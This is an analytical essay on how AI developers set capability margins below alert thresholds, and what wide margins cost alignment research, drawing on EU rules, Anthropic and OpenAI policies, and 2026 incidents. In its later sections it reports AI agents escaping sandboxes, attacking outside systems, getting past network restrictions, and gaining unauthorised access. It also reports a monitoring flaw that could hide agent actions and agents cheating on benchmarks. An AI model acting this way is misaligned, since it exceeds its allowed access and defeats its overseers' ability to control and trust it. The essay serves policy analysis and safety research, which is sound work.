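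The Commission enforces the AI Act rather than the voluntary Code, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. So the Commission can't fault a developer just for having a margin of three instead of six. But it can ask for the calculation and test the model to check it. That takes skilled staff, and when the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

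The public will probably see much less than the AI Office. Developers have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report has to cover the results and the safeguards in general terms, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the margin. The five blank entries in the Future of Life Institute's comparison therefore don't prove that those developers had nothing to report. The entries also date from November 2025, before enforcement began, and developers that had not signed the Code did not have to follow it.

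### Outside review and state law in the United States

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a third-party review about once a year. Stelling and colleagues gave this commitment a score of 75% for external audit but noted that Anthropic had limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written an elicitation assessment but had no mandate to judge whether it was right.

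Since Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3, outsiders have reviewed the substance of some of its findings. METR reviewed findings on automated research, and MCNAIR reviewed findings on novel weapons. Both reviews were more useful for judging a margin than a check of procedure would have been. The next auditor could ask Anthropic to state its allowance for later elicitation gains as a number, then try to get a higher score from the model than the one the allowance was based on.

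California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Unless regulators also require a number, the law may discourage developers from giving the detail about margins that outsiders need. A developer that publishes "a sixfold margin, renewed every six months" gives the state something it can check, and so takes much more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate headroom".

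### Signs of a poor margin

An auditor with any level of access can use the list below. They can check the first few signs using only public documents, but the later ones require transcripts, access to the model or some years of records.

- **The margin has no number or end date.** No developer scored above 50% for explaining how it allows for post-training enhancements, and the European Code accepts any "appropriate" margin.
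- **The developer tests often but allows nothing for gains between tests.** Naver scored 90% for its testing schedule and 0% for its allowance.
- **The report doesn't match elicitation methods to tests.** OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 that rarely refuses, but readers can't tell which scores came from it.
- **The number of tries or the harness is missing.** A 2% success rate can look like 22% or 64%, and one model scored anywhere from 20% to 80% depending on its harness.
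- **The developer relies on an older model that nobody assessed.** The Code allows this for models released before its publication.
- **The model fails easy tasks, or its score drops after the developer excludes some runs.** METR treats the first as a possible elicitation problem and the second as evidence of gaming.
- **The reviewer saw only a handful of transcripts.** Five samples can easily miss a fault that affects 15% of runs.
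- **Outside testers had only the ordinary product.** Refusals can hide what the model can do, and without fine-tuning the testers may miss ability that the model conceals.
- **The developer can block publication.** None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside findings.
- **A second team beats the score by far more than the developer allowed for.** In the worked example, going from 5 hours to 16 should happen only about 1% of the time.
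- **Gains keep exceeding the median forecast.** Five in a row would happen by chance only 3% of the time, if the gains were independent.

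## What a wide margin costs alignment research

The signs above all point to a margin that is too narrow, but a margin can also be too wide, because alignment researchers may lose the use of every model that measures above the alert level. A developer can estimate how many months of use they would lose, and then how much research they could have done in that time.

### Converting a margin into months

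Suppose models in the worked example become useful for alignment research at a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The capability threshold is 40 hours, so the usable band covers a factor of 16, or four doublings. If the horizon of the developer's newest model doubles every four months, crossing the band takes 16 months.

For a doubling time of $d$ months, a margin $g$, a lower edge $L$ and a capability threshold $T$, the time left below the alert level is

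$$d\,\log_2\frac{T}{gL}\ \text{months}.$$

The 95% margin from the worked example is a factor of 6.3, or 2.65 doublings. That leaves 1.35 doublings, which take about 5.4 months.

| Margin | Alert level | Time left, doubling every 4 months | Time left, doubling every 7 months | Share of the band lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20 hours | 12 months | 21 months | 25% |
| 6.3x | 6.4 hours | 5.4 months | 9.5 months | 66% |
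| 10x | 4 hours | 2.7 months | 4.7 months | 83% |
| 16x or more | 2.5 hours or less | None | None | 100% |

Widening the margin from 6.3x (95% coverage) to 10x (99%) halves the time left. Some of the margins calculated earlier, such as the factor of 32 for thick tails, are wider than the whole band, so the alert would go off before any model became useful.

The two doubling times are the ends of the range METR has found. Slower progress gives researchers more months under any given margin, but it doesn't change the share of time they lose, which depends only on the sizes of the margin and the band.

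The point at which models become useful for alignment research matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. The 6.3x margin leaves 9.4 months if that point is 1.25 hours instead of 2.5, but no time if it is 10 hours.

Counting months also treats them all as equally valuable, and it ignores the last model below the alert level, which researchers can keep using. Suppose instead that the value of a month of help is proportional to the horizon of the best model available. Researchers then lose 58% of the value in the band with the 6.3x margin and 71% with the 10x margin. But if a problem needs a model with a 20-hour horizon, extra months with a 6-hour model may not help at all.

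### When better elicitation also helps researchers

This count is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out any benefit researchers would get from the later elicitation gains that the margin guards against. A scaffold that helps a model finish a long hacking task may also help it finish a long experiment.

In the worked example, the median gain over six months is one doubling, so a model that passed at 6.4 hours would then be working at about 12.8 hours. If researchers can adopt the same methods, they get back one of the margin's 2.65 doublings, and the share of the band lost falls from 66% to 41%. The remaining loss comes from the part of the margin that covers unusually large gains.

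Researchers may not keep this benefit for long, because the improved model will set off the alert at its next test. They can keep using the model only if stronger safeguards are ready by then.

### The same count in effective compute

Anthropic's old 6x buffer was in effective compute, so converting it into months requires a growth rate for effective compute. If that grows 15-fold a year, a factor of six takes

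$$12\times\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 15}\approx 7.9\ \text{months}.$$

At 30-fold a year it takes 6.3 months.

Both rates fall within the range implied by estimates in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, about 12-fold a year without post-training enhancements and 35-fold with them. At those rates, the buffer corresponds to 8.7 and 6 months of progress, respectively. The estimates date from 2025 and are partly informal, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

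A 6x buffer in compute would therefore take up six to eight months of the 16-month band, while a 6.3x margin in time horizon takes up 10.6 months. Although the two factors are nearly equal, the time-horizon margin leaves researchers with about three or four fewer months.

Without its allowance for training between tests, the 6x buffer would be 1.5x, which equals less than two months at either rate. A developer that tested more often could have narrowed the buffer and kept more of the band without reducing its allowance for elicitation.

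### What the alert triggers

The table shows the losses if researchers may not use any model above the alert level. A developer can instead let them keep using these models under stronger safeguards, or only for some kinds of work.

Stronger safeguards take time to set up and use some computing. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between workloads. At 20%, a fixed computing budget would leave about 83% for the research.

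The next table applies this figure to the worked example. It also assumes, purely for illustration, that the safeguards take a month to set up, during which nobody uses the new models, and that restrictions rule out half of the research.

| Response to the alert | Months lost with a 6.3x margin | Months lost with a 10x margin |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use under stronger safeguards | 2.6 | 3.1 |
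| Restricted use | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| No use | 10.6 | 13.3 |

The developer's response affects alignment research more than the size of the margin does. If the developer keeps using the model under safeguards, widening the margin from 6.3x to 10x delays researchers by about two weeks. Banning all use with the 6.3x margin delays them far more than continued use with the 10x margin.

One real example of the mildest response is Anthropic's decision to apply its level 3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. It kept its models in use and later described the costs to the company as "reasonable", but it doubts that they will stay reasonable at higher levels. The research organisation RAND judges that its own strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" to meet. An alert that required this standard would put a developer in the bottom row of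 the table.

### What models can do for alignment research

The months above the alert level help only if models in the band can do useful alignment research. The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one by training a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes.

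The agents could see their scores on three to five safety benchmarks but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues used a separate, hidden benchmark to check whether the improvement carried over. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a developer could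 afford to run many agents.

Some of the results suggest that researchers can do a lot with a model below the alert level:

- Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it brought that version to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.
- When Chen and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, they detected no loss in performance. A developer might therefore be able to impose that restriction cheaply.
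- When the agents could no longer read each other's results, they closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 23.3%. A scaffold built for research may make weaker models useful, and so lower the bottom edge of the band.

The last two results come from single runs on sycophancy, and the early Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment-related training. It was also only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on a general capability index (158 to 156). A model at 6.4 hours may have much more trouble aligning one at 40 hours.

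Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Hill-climbing on a single benchmark didn't produce methods that generalised. Rare or unknown failures have no benchmark, and some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

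In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of work that those benchmarks leave out. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

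The agents did all the engineering and began with hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Only one of the two questions is close to alignment research. It concerns the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built for. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. However, a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

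The main agents in both studies ran on Opus 4.8, so the different outcomes suggest that the usable band starts at different levels for different kinds of research. A model may be useful for reducing a failure that a benchmark can measure but still be poor at deciding what to study. If open-ended alignment research requires a 10-hour model, a developer with an alert level of 6.4 hours can't use its models for any of that research, but can still use them for some research with measurable results.

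Claims about AI research as a whole are less informative because they don't separate alignment research from work that makes models more capable. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

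That distinction matters because faster capability research also shortens the time models spend in the band. If AI help cut the doubling time from four months to two, models would cross the band in eight months, and a 6.3x margin would leave only 2.7 of those months. Alignment researchers would then have to work twice as fast to get the same amount done.

### What stopped during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. These pauses show which kinds of work a developer can stop without stopping the rest, but not how a developer would respond to an alert level, because security incidents prompted most of them.

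In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped all use of its frontier models in research clusters where a run could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. In August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

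OpenAI's precautionary classification of Astra that month added to the work. Many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment workloads first. Heath (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety. Safety research may therefore have fallen less than other research, or even risen.

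Anthropic had begun earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of roughly a month in April on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models. After three July incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, it paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That argument can be consistent with the earlier pauses, because pausing some training environments doesn't stop the use of finished models.

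OpenAI's September pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in training got past network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI then stopped all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. That would also rule out automated alignment research like Chen and colleagues', since their agents need tools to run experiments. OpenAI allowed some exceptions. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws.

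The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is about 2% of the 16-month band in the worked example, and the two-week pause in August is about 3%. A margin that put models off limits for 10.6 months would be much more disruptive than either pause.

Neither company has reported how much safety research it lost. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no breakdown. The only cost estimate is in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which cites experts who thought OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. To measure how much safety research was lost, a developer would have to record which alignment experiments it cancelled or delayed, and how long the delays lasted.

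### The case for a narrow margin

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* gives the basic argument for using the band. It describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can do a great deal for safety but can't yet disempower humanity. If this period is short, a developer that keeps its best models from researchers wastes much of it.

Carlsmith includes restraining AI development among the things AI could help with, and he doesn't argue for racing through the sweet spot. A developer can stay in the sweet spot longer if it stops training new models but keeps using its current ones. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to banning the use of models than to delaying the next one.

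Karnofsky (2026), however, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity. (Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but was giving his own views.) Anthropic makes a related argument in the policy itself. As GovAI summarises it, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible developers and lose its ability to do safety research.

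GovAI largely accepted that the problem is real, but a company has an obvious interest in believing that safety depends on its staying ahead, and the claim is hard to test. Chen and colleagues used a frontier model to run their agents but did most of their experiments on small open-weight models. A company a few months behind could probably do similar work, but it would have more trouble studying failures that appear only in the newest systems.

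Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. His example is the precaution Anthropic took in May 2025. More than nine months later, even after a large controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks outsiders would mostly see a unilateral slowdown in the grey zone as a false alarm. A wider margin makes that reaction more likely because it triggers the alert earlier, when there is less evidence to convince them.

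If crossing a threshold triggers a severe response, that can also distort the test for whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. With a wider margin, a developer would face this pressure sooner and with more of its models.

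These objections are strong against an early alert that triggers a pause, but much weaker against one that triggers safeguards the developer can build. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting the company to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks, because that goal was ambitious but achievable.

### The case for a wide margin

The July incidents are a good reason to doubt that developers can safely keep using models above the alert level just by adding safeguards. Anthropic found that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to escape an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Both companies then strengthened their controls, but OpenAI still had the September incident. Its automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

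These incidents show that a developer may need longer than it expects to find the faults in its safeguards, though none shows that an elicitation margin was too small. Anthropic, for example, was deliberately testing models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A wider margin gives outsiders time to check such fixes before the model becomes dangerous.

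Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument about time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that slowing down means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. On this view, a developer should set its margin by how long its safeguards take to build and check. If the safeguards take nine months, a margin that gives three months' warning is too narrow, even if it covers the expected elicitation gains well.

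The harm from too narrow a margin may also be permanent. A developer can lift unneeded restrictions, and researchers can then make up some of the lost work, but the developer can't recall a stolen model or undo a major attack. This is a reason to treat a shortfall in the margin as much worse than an unused doubling, and the 95% margin already does so with its ratio of 19 to 1. But the ratio should also account for lost alignment research. If that research would have prevented a later catastrophe, losing it could also do permanent harm, and the developer should then choose a narrower margin.

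Some of the lost research may be worth less than it seems. Bowkis and others (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to check, because reviewers may miss the errors. A developer relying on this research might trust a safeguard that doesn't work. The lost months are most valuable where people or benchmarks can reliably tell good research from bad.

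People can also use the extra time for their own research. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, its staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They put those environments back into use only after fixing them.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to see what would have happened without such checks. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that the month spent on repairs was useful for alignment, though Anthropic was assessing its own decision and didn't compare it with a month of normal research.

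How much time researchers gain or lose depends on what other developers do. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of alignment research. If one developer gives up AI help for the 10.6 months above its alert level while its rivals carry on, it loses the equivalent of 10.6 months of unaided human work before models reach the threshold. If every leading developer stops training for six months at the alert level but keeps using its existing models, researchers gain the equivalent of twelve months of unaided work. Developers can still use the rest of the band once the safeguards are ready.

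In its August post, Anthropic called for the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. Without one, a developer that stops alone can't know whether it is delaying dangerous models or just leaving others to build them first.
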